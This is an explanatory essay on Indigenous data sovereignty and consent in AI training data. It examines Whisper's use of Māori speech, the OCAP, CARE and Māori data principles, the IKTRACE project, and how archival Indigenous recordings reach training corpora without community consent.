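# Indigenous data sovereignty and consent in AI training data

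## Indigenous data and how foundation models are trained

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about themselves, their languages, knowledge and lands. The way companies now build AI can conflict with this right. In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Of these, 1,381 hours were in te reo Māori, the language of New Zealand's Indigenous people. Māori technologists objected that nobody had asked for permission.

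Papa Reo, a language project of the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, was excited by the chance to adapt Whisper into a bilingual Māori and English model, but its staff were troubled by where the recordings used to train Whisper came from. In a critique quoted in the Open University's *Cultural Case Study*, they argued that the communities behind a dataset should decide whether anyone uses it, and for what. Chandran reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (2023) that other Indigenous specialists thought such tools could help revive their languages, but feared that harvesting data without consent would lead to abuse and distort their cultures.

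### What counts as Indigenous data

In *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples defines Indigenous data as data, information or knowledge, in any medium, that concern Indigenous peoples, come from them or may affect them. This definition, which the following sections use, covers languages, cultures, genetic data, environments and resources. A census table, a tape of a ceremonial song, a list of medicinal plants and a satellite image of a people's territory are therefore all Indigenous data.

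"May affect" is a broad phrase, and the Expert Mechanism, a group of specialists who advise the UN Human Rights Council, does not attach the same rights to all the data it covers. The Mechanism distinguishes between data explicitly about Indigenous peoples, data that include them when totals are broken down by group, and data that may affect them indirectly. Consent, access and governance cannot work identically for all three. A people may have a claim to any data that fall under the definition, but the strength of that claim depends on the data.

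Indigenous data sovereignty covers the creation, collection, analysis, sharing, reuse and control of Indigenous data. The Expert Mechanism distinguishes it from Indigenous data governance, which means the rules, bodies and procedures through which a people exercises that control. Only Indigenous peoples can realise data sovereignty, but a ministry, university or company can put data governance into practice by following the rules a people has set for its data.

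Three more familiar ideas sit close by, and readers often mistake one of them for the whole claim.

A state's data sovereignty usually means that its own laws govern the data generated or stored within its borders. This can still leave an Indigenous people without control over data about them. Researchers in Norway have gathered information on ethnic background and language for various studies, and a Sami data network told the Expert Mechanism that the Sami neither control nor own this information. Norwegian law may nonetheless govern all of it. Similarly, moving a Māori archive from a server in Virginia to one in Wellington would change which state's courts have power over it, but might not change who decides how it is used.

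Personal privacy protects identifiable individuals. A developer can often meet a privacy objection by removing names, but removing a singer's name leaves the song itself in the data, and the location of a sacred site may contain no personal information. Data use can also harm a group without identifying any one member, for instance when an analysis stigmatises a whole people.

Copyright generally belongs to whoever made a particular work or recording, and it expires. A ceremonial song older than living memory has no living author, but the visiting scholar who recorded it may hold the rights to the recording. Nobody can hold copyright in a language. UBC Indigenous Initiatives says in *AI Reflections*, an introduction from the University of British Columbia, that copyright and other intellectual property rules fit Indigenous data poorly because they were not designed for data that communities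 own and look after collectively.

### The UN Declaration and free, prior and informed consent

The claim rests mainly on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007 and whose legal force varies from country to country. Under article 3, Indigenous peoples have the right to self-determination, which means they freely determine their political status and pursue their own economic, social and cultural development. Under article 31, they have the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions. These include oral traditions, literatures, designs, performing arts, medicines, seeds and genetic resources. The article also gives them intellectual property rights over all of this and requires states to take effective measures, together with Indigenous peoples,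 to recognise and protect these rights.

Neither article mentions data, but the Expert Mechanism describes the right to access and control data as implied by these and several other articles. This is easy to argue for a recorded song, since article 31 already covers oral traditions and performing arts, and a recording is only a way of keeping them. For health statistics or satellite images, the argument has to rely on self-determination, because a people can hardly govern its own affairs if outsiders control the information it would base its decisions on.

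The Declaration also relies on a standard called free, prior and informed consent, or FPIC. Consent is free if nobody has used pressure to get it, prior if it comes before the act, and informed if the people concerned know what will be done and what effects it will have. They must also be able to refuse, because otherwise the procedure is only a consultation. The standard is best known from mines, dams and other projects on Indigenous land. The Expert Mechanism holds that data collection should also follow it at all levels. It also advises states and companies that Indigenous data governance covers the use of data by generative AI. Applied strictly, the standard requires developers to ask for consent before they copy the data and to explain how a general-purpose model will be used, which they may not yet know.

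### Where the movement came from

For generations before machine learning, researchers, governments and churches collected material on Indigenous peoples, often without consent, and neither returned it nor used it for the communities' benefit. UBC Indigenous Initiatives links this history directly to AI, because others published and then digitised the material, and bots that gather training data can now reach whatever is openly accessible. In some places, people have also grown tired of research that does ask for their participation. The Expert Mechanism reports "research fatigue" in Greenland, where many Inuit are weary of constant studies that bring no noticeable improvement to their communities.

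An organised response developed in Canada in the 1990s, when First Nations people working on health surveys set out terms for controlling the results. These terms became the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession). *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2016), edited by Kukutai, a Māori demographer, and Taylor, an Australian population geographer, gave the wider field its name. Its contributors came from Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and included Megan Davis, one of the lawyers who drafted the UN Declaration. The book starts from the Declaration and argues that Indigenous peoples have inherent and inalienable rights over the collection, ownership and application of data about them, their ways of life and their territories.

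Its sixteen chapters are mostly about censuses, health records and tribal databases, and the preface names two opposing problems: the misuse of traditional knowledge, and a lack of reliable data on Indigenous peoples that leaves governments unable to see how those peoples are faring. The lack of data persists. According to the Expert Mechanism, Cameroon's most recent census dates from 2005 and contained no breakdown by ethnic group. Norway does not break its statistics down by ethnicity at all, partly because of how such figures have been misused before. Members of the movement often want more data, collected on their terms, so the movement is not a campaign to keep data locked up.

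All four countries represented among the book's contributors have national networks, several of them older than the book. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance promotes the networks' shared aims internationally. In 2019 it issued the CARE Principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), an international counterpart to OCAP. Kukutai's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Indigenous Data Governance* (2024), a paper for the UN study, describes how the field has become "a rapidly growing social movement" as well as a line of research.

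### How a foundation model is trained

Developers train a foundation model on very broad data, and people then adapt it to many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT. Whisper, a similar model for speech, is a convenient example because *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was built.

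The model is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The smallest version of Whisper has 39 million weights and the largest has 1.55 billion. Before training, the weights are set more or less at random and the model's output is gibberish.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. For the original Whisper models, Radford and colleagues collected audio with transcripts from the internet, filtered out transcripts that looked machine-made, and cut the recordings into 30-second segments. For each segment, the model predicts the transcript piece by piece. The training program compares the prediction with the real transcript, calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. It then repeats the process with other segments. The models went through just over a million such updates, each based on 256 segments, which covered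 the whole collection two or three times. A language model learns in the same way from text, by predicting the next word or part of a word.

The model learns Māori from whatever Māori is in the collection, along with everything else, without anyone setting out to teach it. By the count that Papa Reo cites, Māori made up about one hour in every 490, though this is an estimate because software sorted the audio by language. The developers did not need to know any Māori or anyone who speaks it. The result was also fairly poor. On a standard test of translating speech into English, the improved large model scored 10.2 for Māori and 34.6 for German (higher is better).

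Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change how the model behaves or make it good at a particular task. During development, Radford and colleagues noticed that Whisper kept inserting names for the people speaking, nearly always the wrong ones, because many of the web transcripts had included speakers' names. They fixed this with a brief round of fine-tuning on transcripts without names. Papa Reo also considered using fine-tuning to make a bilingual model, by starting from Whisper's weights and continuing to train on good Māori recordings.

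Once trained, a model runs on its weights alone and no longer needs the recordings. The contribution of the 1,381 hours of Māori audio is spread across weights that hundreds of thousands of other hours also shaped, rather than stored separately, although models can sometimes closely reproduce pieces of their training data. Developers can therefore publish a model's weights without its training data. OpenAI released Whisper's weights for anyone to download and kept the dataset private. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell, in *Māori language governance & removal*, proposed working with Māori on how their data could be used, and retraining the model without te reo. The answer was that only OpenAI had the data, so only OpenAI could retrain. Meanwhile, anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune them for a new purpose without dealing with the people whose speech helped produce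 them.

### Why one person's permission does not settle the matter

A collective right belongs to a people as a whole, which exercises it through its own institutions. It is more than the members' individual rights added together, and an individual member cannot waive it. Collective consent is permission that the people gives through its own decision-making body.

Suppose a singer lets a linguist record a ceremonial song. She can agree to the use of her voice, but if her people's custom reserves the song for certain families or occasions, she may have no authority to release it to the world, and signing a form does not give her that authority. Decades later an archive puts the tape online, a crawler copies it, and the song becomes a handful of 30-second segments. Nobody has asked the people whose song it is, though everyone who handled the tape may have acted in good faith.

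A language needs a somewhat different argument, because speaking it in public reveals no secret. One argument is that knowledge is held collectively. Shedlock, interviewed in The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, calls individual ownership of data a very Pākehā (New Zealand European) idea, because many people hold the knowledge of a whānau, hapū or iwi (a family, clan or tribe) at any one time, so no single holder can dispose of it. This will not persuade anyone who thinks information is either private property or free to all.

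The other argument concerns effects, and even that sceptic should give it weight. Training a speech recogniser takes many hours of recordings from many speakers, and once it works, it also works on the speech of people who refused to contribute. Papa Reo gives the example of an authoritarian government that could fine-tune a model like Whisper and use it to monitor an Indigenous group. Each speaker who agrees is deciding, in a small way, for everyone who speaks the language, so it seems reasonable that they should all have some say.

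The individual's permission is still needed, and the singer can refuse the use of her own voice even if her council approves. Disagreement is harder to resolve when a speaker wants to contribute but the community does not want them to. The Expert Mechanism asks for both individual and collective consent without ranking them, and the Māori data sovereignty principles of 2018 provide only that collective rights will prevail over individual ones "in some contexts". Developers also need to work out which collective to ask. The Pulitzer Center reported that each iwi has its own accent, idioms and regional histories. A recording of an elder may therefore concern one iwi more directly than Māori in general, and a developer who obtains a single permission for "the Māori language" may have asked the wrong people.

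## What OCAP, CARE and Māori data sovereignty require of a dataset builder

Developers who accept that a people should have a say over data about them can find the most detailed guidance in the OCAP principles from Canada, the Māori data sovereignty principles from New Zealand and the international CARE Principles. These were written mostly for research projects and official records, where someone designs a study and knows whom it concerns. In pretraining, by contrast, a crawler copies enormous numbers of web pages, and the developer finds out later, if ever, that some of them contain Indigenous data.

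Whether scraping can satisfy a principle therefore depends largely on timing. A developer can still comply after copying the data if the principle requires better records or a share of the gains, but not if it requires the people's decision beforehand.

### OCAP

The health-survey committee that drew up OCAP in 1998 began with "ownership, control and access" and added possession soon afterwards. The First Nations Information Governance Centre describes the four principles as inseparable in *Ownership, Control, Access and Possession (OCAP™)* (2014). It also says they are not a checklist, because each First Nation interprets them in light of its own values, history and institutions.

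Ownership means that a First Nation collectively owns its information, just as a person owns their personal information. A dataset builder would have to identify which First Nation owns each item and act as a steward who answers to that nation. Scraping alone cannot achieve this, because although a developer could identify many of the owners after copying the pages, those owners would not have appointed the developer as their steward.

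Control covers data from collection through use and disclosure to destruction. The builder would need permission before collecting any data and would have to destroy it on request. Removing the data's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting files from a corpus.

Access has two parts. First Nations must be able to reach data about themselves no matter who holds it, and they decide who else may access it. A developer that scraped its corpus could still meet the first requirement by letting First Nations search it, but not if it kept the dataset private, as OpenAI did with Whisper's. It could not meet the second, because it accessed the data without letting First Nations decide whether it could.

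Possession means physical control of the data. This is the hardest principle to reconcile with scraping, because a crawler makes copies for someone else to hold. The Centre accepts that a First Nation may choose an outside organisation to look after its data. Training could then take place on the nation's own servers or those of a steward it trusts, but only with the nation's agreement.

The Centre's account of one set of Canadian health records shows why possession matters. In 2001 Health Canada, the federal health department, began giving pharmacy claims data on First Nations patients to Brogan, a consulting firm that offered them for sale to drug companies. The department removed names but left in markers that identified communities. It did not tell First Nations until 2007, after it had agreed to extend the arrangement for another five years. Officials reasoned that no privacy interest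 remained once the names were gone. A developer who assumes that removing names from a web corpus is enough is reasoning in the same way.

Hiring First Nations engineers would not make a corpus compliant with OCAP. The First Nations Information Governance Centre welcomes such involvement but points out that an individual on a team is not accountable to First Nations and cannot decide for them. A developer also cannot apply OCAP to Indigenous data in general. *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* calls them "specifically First Nations—not Indigenous" principles. The Centre registered the name as a trademark after finding that researchers and others were misrepresenting what it meant.

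### The Māori principles

Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, groups its requirements under six Māori concepts in *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018). The table applies these requirements to assembling a pretraining corpus.

| Principle | What the builder would have to do | Can scraping meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rangatiratanga (authority) | Leave decisions about collecting, storing and reusing Māori data to Māori, and keep the data in New Zealand whenever possible | No. The copying comes before any decision |
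| Whakapapa (relationships, literally genealogy) | Record where data came from, why and in what context someone collected them, and who was involved | In part. A crawler can save an address and a date, but rarely the history behind a page |
| Whanaungatanga (obligations) | Balance individuals' rights with those of their group, and answer to the communities the data come from | Only afterwards, if the builder identifies those communities |
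| Kotahitanga (collective benefit) | Design the project so that Māori benefit, and help to develop a Māori data workforce | Yes, though only if the builder does much more than scrape |
| Manaakitanga (reciprocity) | Obtain free, prior and informed consent, and avoid analysis that stigmatises or blames Māori | No, as regards consent. Filters could remove some demeaning text |
| Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) | Store and transfer data so that Māori can go on caring for them, under Māori protocols | No. Once copies spread, Māori cannot look after them |

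Under the whakapapa principle, data should also be organised in categories that are useful to Māori. An iwi cannot identify its own recordings from a single label for te reo Māori, like the one in Whisper's data, and a language detector will miss a museum catalogue that describes Māori carvings in English. Brown, West and colleagues (2026), in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty*, describe a similar problem in New Zealand's universities, which have no means of tracking the Māori research data they hold. Māori cannot govern data that nobody can find, so a developer who wanted to hand over authority would first have to identify the relevant data, which would be a large job.

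The consent requirement has a qualification that matters for general-purpose models: "Less defined types of consent shall be balanced by stronger governance arrangements." A developer who cannot predict how people will use a model might therefore ask for broad consent, provided that Māori keep a continuing say, for instance through a body that can refuse particular uses. A developer who scrapes the data has no consent of any kind and so cannot rely on this qualification.

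Under kaitiakitanga, Māori also decide which data are tapu (restricted) and which are noa (open), so a people can choose openness. Brown and colleagues describe kaitiakitanga as caring for data rather than simply owning them. OCAP starts from ownership instead, but a crawler's operator would violate both.

### CARE and its answer to FAIR

CARE is partly a response to the FAIR principles, which call for scientific data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016) published them in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*. By the criteria in *Unlocking the Power of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Medicine*, a FAIR dataset has a permanent identifier, an entry in a searchable index, a standard method of retrieval for people and software, shared vocabularies, a clear licence and a detailed record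 of its origin. A restricted archive can be FAIR if it makes clear who may have access and on what conditions.

FAIR covers the data but not the circumstances in which they were collected. A collection of tapes could meet every criterion even if the person who made them had lied to the singers. FAIR requires a clear licence, but not that the person who granted it had the authority to do so. In *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance objects that principles like FAIR encourage sharing "while ignoring power differentials and historical contexts".

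*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) traces the principles to a 2018 workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, where participants compared Indigenous frameworks, including OCAP and the Māori principles, with mainstream ones. They decided that the mainstream frameworks already dealt adequately with the data themselves, and wrote the CARE principles about people and purpose, for data holders to apply alongside the mainstream ones.

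*Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the full text of CARE, which divides each principle into three parts. Collective benefit means that Indigenous communities should share fairly in any value that others create from their data, and should be able to use the data themselves. A developer could arrange this after scraping, but could not decide alone what counts as a benefit. The Cherokee Nation, for example, supports only research that addresses Cherokee needs, so a chatbot that is mildly useful to everyone might not qualify.

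Authority to control includes collective and individual rights to free, prior and informed consent, so it excludes scraping without permission. It also gives Indigenous peoples a say in how data identify and represent them. In a pretraining corpus, this would include choices that engineers usually make alone, such as which language labels to use and which pages a quality filter discards.

CARE's Responsibility principle calls for public evidence of how the use of Indigenous data supports the people concerned, and for relationships of respect and trust that those people define. A dataset builder can publish evidence at any time, but relationships are harder to build at the scale of the web. Indigenous peoples make up more than 5,000 distinct cultures in over 90 countries, and a general crawl may pick up material from many of them.

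Under CARE's Ethics principle, Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, and Indigenous peoples judge what is harmful. A builder would have to pass on any limits on reuse and avoid data that portray a people as a collection of problems, because such portrayals can do material damage. In the 1970s, researchers announced the unfavourable results of a study of alcoholism in Barrow, Alaska, at a press conference in Philadelphia. According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre, people from Barrow suffered stigma and the municipality's bond rating fell. A developer could filter a scraped corpus for such portrayals, but only with guidance from the people described.

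Carroll, Herczog and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures*, suggest that when datasets mix Indigenous and other data, each Indigenous item should carry a machine-readable record of its origin and indicate whom to approach for consent, so that automated systems can handle it appropriately. In principle, a crawler could then comply by skipping the item until someone consented. It would also have to skip any unlabelled page that might contain Indigenous data, which today would mean skipping most of what exists. But Carroll and colleagues also argue that leaving Indigenous data out essentially erases Indigenous peoples from data-driven systems and biases the results.

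### Local standards come before CARE

*CARE Directs Us Home*, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's 2025 communiqué, treats CARE as a minimum standard for all Indigenous data and gives priority to a people's own principles where they exist. Communities without their own rules can use CARE as a starting point for writing guidance. Local rules take priority because they make it clear which rights-holders a data user has to answer to, which an international standard does not do on its own. Adopting CARE once for a whole corpus is therefore not enough. A builder would need to follow each people's own rules, such as OCAP for First Nations data and the Karuk Tribe's research policy for Karuk data. The Alliance also applies CARE to data that others have already collected, including existing training sets.

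The local standards are more than translations of CARE. The Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations, based its principles on CARE, but its *Sámi Ownership and Data Access (SODA)* gives their purpose as control over data that the Sámi "have been involved in producing". This is narrower than all data about the Sámi, since it plainly covers a Sámi speaker's recordings but perhaps not an outsider's travel article. SODA also has ownership in its name, whereas none of CARE's twelve parts mentions ownership. For Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander data, the local standard is the 2018 principles of the Maiam nayri Wingara collective, which were among the sources for CARE.

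Māori researchers have extended their data sovereignty principles to algorithms. Tikanga in Technology's *Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023) begins with the same principle of rangatiratanga, and Brown and colleagues describe the wider framework as a way to examine working algorithms from a Māori perspective. This matters because rules about data alone might not cover a developer who deletes every Māori file but keeps using the weights trained on them.

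### Does public material remain under a people's authority?

Carleton University says on its web page about Indigenous data sovereignty that anyone using Indigenous data must, without exception, get the community's consent first, even if the data are open. This conflicts with developers' most obvious defence, that they copied only what was already public.

1. A people has authority over its knowledge, languages and records as well as over its land.
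2. It keeps this authority unless it gives it up through its own institutions.
3. When an outsider or a single member publishes something, the people has not given anything up.
4. Much of the Indigenous material on the web got there in this way.

If all four are true, a developer cannot conclude from the fact that something is public that it is free to use.

Supporters of open knowledge can object to the first premise by arguing that knowledge is unlike land, because copying a song doesn't deprive its owners of it the way taking a field does. They can add that control over information has a long record of growing at everyone else's expense. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) recounts the legal scholar James Boyle's description of expanding intellectual property as a second enclosure movement, which fences off the public domain much as landowners once fenced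 off common land. If a people had authority over everything that may affect it, a journalist might also need a council's permission to report that the council had misspent money. Even the First Nations Information Governance Centre, which wants changes to Canada's access-to-information law, says such laws rightly support government accountability.

Sharing information can harm a community even when the community still has all of it, as Barrow did after the press conference. The history of commons also supports unrestricted copying less than the comparison with enclosure suggests. Garrido-Merchán explains that the economist Elinor Ostrom distinguished open access, where anyone can take what they like, from a commons that a defined community governs by its own rules. A song that custom reserves for certain families is closer to a governed commons, and an outsider who posts it online overrides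 the rules of the people who shared it. The comparison is imperfect, since Ostrom mainly studied fisheries, pastures and other resources that people can exhaust. Still, people can oppose enclosure without believing that all knowledge should be open to everyone.

The second premise is harder to defend for ordinary facts. Once a people's migration route or the meaning of a common word is general knowledge, it is unclear what keeping authority over it would involve. The premise is much stronger for recordings, ceremonial knowledge and community health data, where someone can still decide whether to make and use another copy.

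The third premise is the most secure, because most people already accept it for individuals. If a hospital employee posts a patient's file online, the patient has not consented to anything, no matter how many people read it. Anyone who accepts collective rights has reason to say the same about a people whose information is posted without its consent.

The fourth premise is a factual claim, and the evidence for it is individual cases rather than proportions. The Centre reported in 2014 that Canada's department for Aboriginal affairs alone held 210 banks of First Nations data. Federal law let members of the public request much of this data once officials had removed personal identifiers, in some cases without notice to the First Nation. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2021 that cultural material in archives had often been collected under duress and with questionable consent. In the 1980s a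 researcher at the University of British Columbia took 883 vials of blood from Nuu-chah-nulth people for a study of arthritis. He later used them for more than 200 publications on subjects including HIV/AIDS and ancient migration.

Indigenous people have also deliberately put a great deal online, including news, dictionaries and lessons. The dispute over this material is whether permission to read it includes permission to train on it. Someone who published a dictionary for learners ten years ago could not have known about foundation models, so they did not give informed consent to this use. An advocate of open knowledge can fairly reply that some people choose licences allowing any use so that others can do things they did not foresee. Such a licence can settle the author's own rights, but it does not show that the author could consent on behalf of their people.

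The argument shifts the burden of proof for songs, recordings, sacred knowledge and data about whole communities, because public availability is weak evidence that the people concerned agreed. It does not justify a veto over every text that mentions a people. Reporting on public officials and scholarship based on public records should stay open, even when a government objects. Institutions can make such distinctions. In 2019 the Smithsonian Institution adopted a directive that identifies digital material needing more care, including items that belong to particular clans or require a certain level of knowledge to view. But its curators can use catalogue records, while a crawler has only the page. A developer who keeps everything the crawler returns is treating every publication as authorised.

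Researchers sometimes complain that OCAP stifles research. The Centre replies that all research ethics involves weighing benefits to society against possible harm, and that OCAP arose partly because researchers had done this badly. This seems right, but the complaint still has some basis, because asking permission takes time and some communities will refuse.

### A test case: IKTRACE

*IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) describes a Carleton University project that had Inuit partners and set out to follow these principles. Its software finds references to Indigenous knowledge in academic literature. Communities could then check how researchers have portrayed them, and the results could inform AI systems, including a planned chatbot.

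The research group had worked with the Kitikmeot Heritage Society, an Inuit organisation in Nunavut, for more than a decade. After a workshop on muskoxen in Cambridge Bay in January 2024, Inuit participants and researchers spent nearly two years developing nine categories for the software to use, and Inuit defined terms in their own way. This comes close to meeting the CARE principle that peoples should have a say in how data represent them. The software also kept the file name and page number of each extract as a basic record of its source.

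The 417 documents were public articles and government reports on the Canadian Arctic from 1990 to 2023, totalling about 31,000 pages. The wider project had a research licence from the Nunavut Research Institute, but Azin and colleagues report no separate decision by the communities described in the documents. They treat relying on published literature as a safeguard that keeps out sacred or undocumented knowledge. This works only if whoever published the documents had the authority to do so, which is in dispute, and it is in tension with their own university's position on open data.

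Azin and colleagues say that all their models were closed-source and accessed through secure connections to outside providers. Two of the three, GLiNER and MiniLM, are small models that anyone can download, so the team could have run them on its own computers. The third, LlamaExtract, raises a more serious problem because it is a hosted service that passes pages to a large language model the user does not choose. It extracted more than 64,000 items, and an early inspection found that some contained invented or misattributed relationships. Since the documents were public, the provider may have received little that it could not have found elsewhere, but neither the researchers nor their partners controlled the system that determined what counted as Inuit knowledge in them.

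The paper describes its categories as aligned with OCAP, although OCAP belongs to First Nations and the partners were Inuit. The team also followed Inuit research guidelines, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance would put first.

Academics have done all the checking so far. One expert reviewed a fifth of GLiNER's results and accepted about 95% of those. Three others, two professors and a doctoral student, reviewed 105 passages that MiniLM had matched to categories. They judged 78% useful to communities but only 65% correctly categorised. All four work closely with Indigenous communities, but no community appointed them to decide on its behalf, so the Centre's objection to relying on individual team members applies to them too.

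One of the Inuit partners' main concerns was credit. For example, they wanted an Elder who coins a new word to be credited for it. But before analysing the documents, the team removed the acknowledgements, where researchers often name the people who helped them. The expert reviewers later asked for clearer recognition of what communities had contributed. The team plans a review by community members in the next phase, but the datasets and the full list of categories are already in a public repository, where a crawler can copy them.

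## How Indigenous material enters training sets without consent

Developers seldom collect Indigenous data directly from Indigenous people. They copy it from websites where archives, churches, universities or community members have posted it, often decades after someone first recorded it or wrote it down. Each successive person who handles a recording tends to know less about what the speaker agreed to, and by the time a crawler copies it, there may be no record of that agreement.

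### From the singer to the website

In March 1890, the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes took an Edison phonograph to Calais, Maine, to test it before an expedition to the Southwest. He recorded Passamaquoddy people singing and telling stories on about thirty wax cylinders, which historians usually count as the first field recordings by an anthropologist. There is no public evidence that a developer has trained a model on them, but their earlier history is well known and much of it is typical.

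The singers recorded on wax had the best chance to stop the recording, because they could have refused to perform. They could hardly have agreed to later copying, since recorded sound was so new, and the recordings don't include the terms on which they sang. O'Neal (2026), in *Global Information Resurgence*, describes a history of "salvage collecting", in which outsiders gathered what they could from peoples they expected to disappear. Collectors who expected this had little reason to record whom to ask later.

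Harvard's Peabody Museum held the cylinder recordings of Passamaquoddy singers until 1970, when they went to the Library of Congress. Either institution could have consulted the tribe before accepting them. The tribe received copies on cassette in the 1980s, some ninety years after the performances. The collector or a museum signs a collection over to an archive, so the singers have no part in the agreement. The archive's catalogue usually names the collector, the place and the date, but any custom about who may hear a song goes unrecorded unless the collector asked about it.

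Digitising a recording removes a practical barrier. To hear a cylinder, someone had to go to the archive and ask staff, who could refuse. Anyone can copy a digital file, and the letters or field notes that bear on permission are often not digitised with it. Archivists and the funders of digitisation can insist on consulting the community first. When the Library of Congress digitised the cylinders again in the 2010s, its staff worked with Passamaquoddy experts, who supplied translations, titles and conditions of use. Institutions can recover some of the lost information this way if someone in the community is willing to do the work.

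Whoever puts the recording online then has to choose a platform and accept its terms. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Te Hiku Media avoided popular global platforms because they require uploaders to sign over certain rights. It built its own platform, Whare Kōrero, which holds about 1,000 hours of speech from native speakers, some of them born in the late nineteenth century. A language teacher with a few dozen recordings is unlikely to be able to build one.

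Even an archive that has handled permission well has a problem once its pages are public. The Digital Archive of Indigenous Language Persistence (DAILP) publishes translations of Cherokee letters, funeral notices, stories and speeches, according to the National Historical Publications & Records Commission's *Digital Archive of Indigenous Language Persistence*. Its founder, Ellen Cushman, is a citizen of the Cherokee Nation. Community members select the documents, approve everything that goes online and keep sensitive material out. But the page that explains this, DAILP's *Culturally Sensitive Information*, is in the project's software repository, so a crawler that copies a funeral notice from the archive does not copy the explanation with it.

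*Seeking Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of Data Scraping* (Cushman, 2026) treats data extraction for large language models as a problem for every digital archive and open-source project, and relates recent scraping bots to older, extractive ways of documenting languages. In the Cherokee case, unlike the Passamaquoddy one, the community agreed to the documents' publication so that people could read and learn from them. The features that help learners, such as a translation beside the original, also make the pages useful for training a translation model.

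### From the website to the model

The page a crawler copies seldom includes the terms that the speaker and the uploader agreed on, which may exist only in a consent form or in someone's memory. Site owners can try to keep crawlers out with notices and technical barriers, but developers can prevent the copying more reliably by not crawling a site until someone has asked the people concerned for permission.

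The next chance to catch a recording used without permission comes when the developer filters the data. For Whisper, Radford and colleagues tried to remove machine-made transcripts by discarding any that were entirely in capitals or lower case, and they also removed near-duplicates. After training an early model, they ranked their sources by size and error rate and inspected them by hand to find poor transcripts. They could also have asked who had made the recordings in each source, but none of the filters they describe involves permission.

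One of the filters could also hide whose language a recording is in. Software compared the language of the audio with the language of the transcript and dropped the pair if they differed, unless the transcript was in English, in which case the team kept the pair as an example of translation. Suppose a teacher posts a Passamaquoddy song with an English translation. The language detector was trained on a dataset of 107 languages that did not include Passamaquoddy, so it would have to label the song as some other language, and the pair could well stay in the collection. Passamaquoddy would then be missing from the dataset's labels, and a count of hours by language would not reveal the song.

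Training requires only audio segments and their transcripts, so a developer who keeps no record of each segment's source cannot later work out whose recordings it used. Outsiders rarely know that training is happening, so only the developer can stop it at this stage. After the developer releases the model's weights, a refusal can no longer fully work, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

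### The Māori recordings in Whisper

OpenAI's Whisper paper reports training on about 1,400 hours of Māori recordings. A reply in a Hugging Face discussion opened by mmitchell confirmed the figure and cited the paper as its source. The paper does not name the websites the recordings came from, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they were radio broadcasts, lessons or something more sensitive.

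The 1,381 hours are best understood as the hours that the software labelled Māori, because the total may contain mistakes. Whisper's collection also included 9,000 hours labelled as Welsh speech with English translations, more than for French or Spanish. Radford and colleagues found that most of this was English audio with English captions that the software had mistaken for Welsh.

On a standard test, the improved large model had a word error rate (the share of words it gets wrong, counting substitutions, deletions and insertions) of 38.5% for Māori, compared with 3.0% for Spanish. Mislabelled recordings could explain part of the gap, but so could poor transcripts or a shortage of data, so the error rate doesn't show how much of the audio was mislabelled. The objection from Māori technologists doesn't depend on the exact number of hours, because using fewer would still have required permission.

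Papa Reo's critique *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023) calls a single model that transcribes many languages ground-breaking. Mahelona and colleagues wondered why Whisper had attracted so little attention while critics were attacking image generators for appropriating artists' work. They asked the developers of Whisper and of FLEURS, the speech dataset used in the test above, where they got their Indigenous data, who gave them access, and who gave them the right to make something from the data and then open-source it. The software developer Willison (2023) quoted these questions.

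The last question distinguishes permission to train a model from permission to publish its weights, which a developer might easily confuse. A community might let a company train a model for a particular service but not publish the weights, because publication would let strangers decide how the model is used later.

The Hugging Face reply gave a partial answer for FLEURS. Native speakers had recorded themselves reading sentences translated from English, and OpenAI had used the recordings to test Whisper, not to train it. No such answer was available for Whisper's own training data. Mahelona, who works at Te Hiku Media, wrote in the same discussion that the group did not want access to the data, only to know what the data were, where they came from and how OpenAI had obtained them. A developer could meet much of this request with a list of sources.

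OpenAI did not respond when Context asked for comment for *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, the original version of Chandran's report. In that article, Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, said Māori should decide whether Apple's Siri speaks Māori. Te Hiku had already turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. Scraping makes such refusals less effective because a company can look for Māori speech elsewhere on the web.

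### Meta and the New Testament recordings

*Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at Meta built speech recognition and speech synthesis for 1,107 languages. They needed the same sort of material in every language, so they used readings of the New Testament. They report taking recordings and text from Faith Comes By Hearing, a Christian non-profit organisation in New Mexico, and from two other online sources, goto bible and bible.com. This gave them 55,000 hours of audio in 1,362 languages, though not all of it had matching text.

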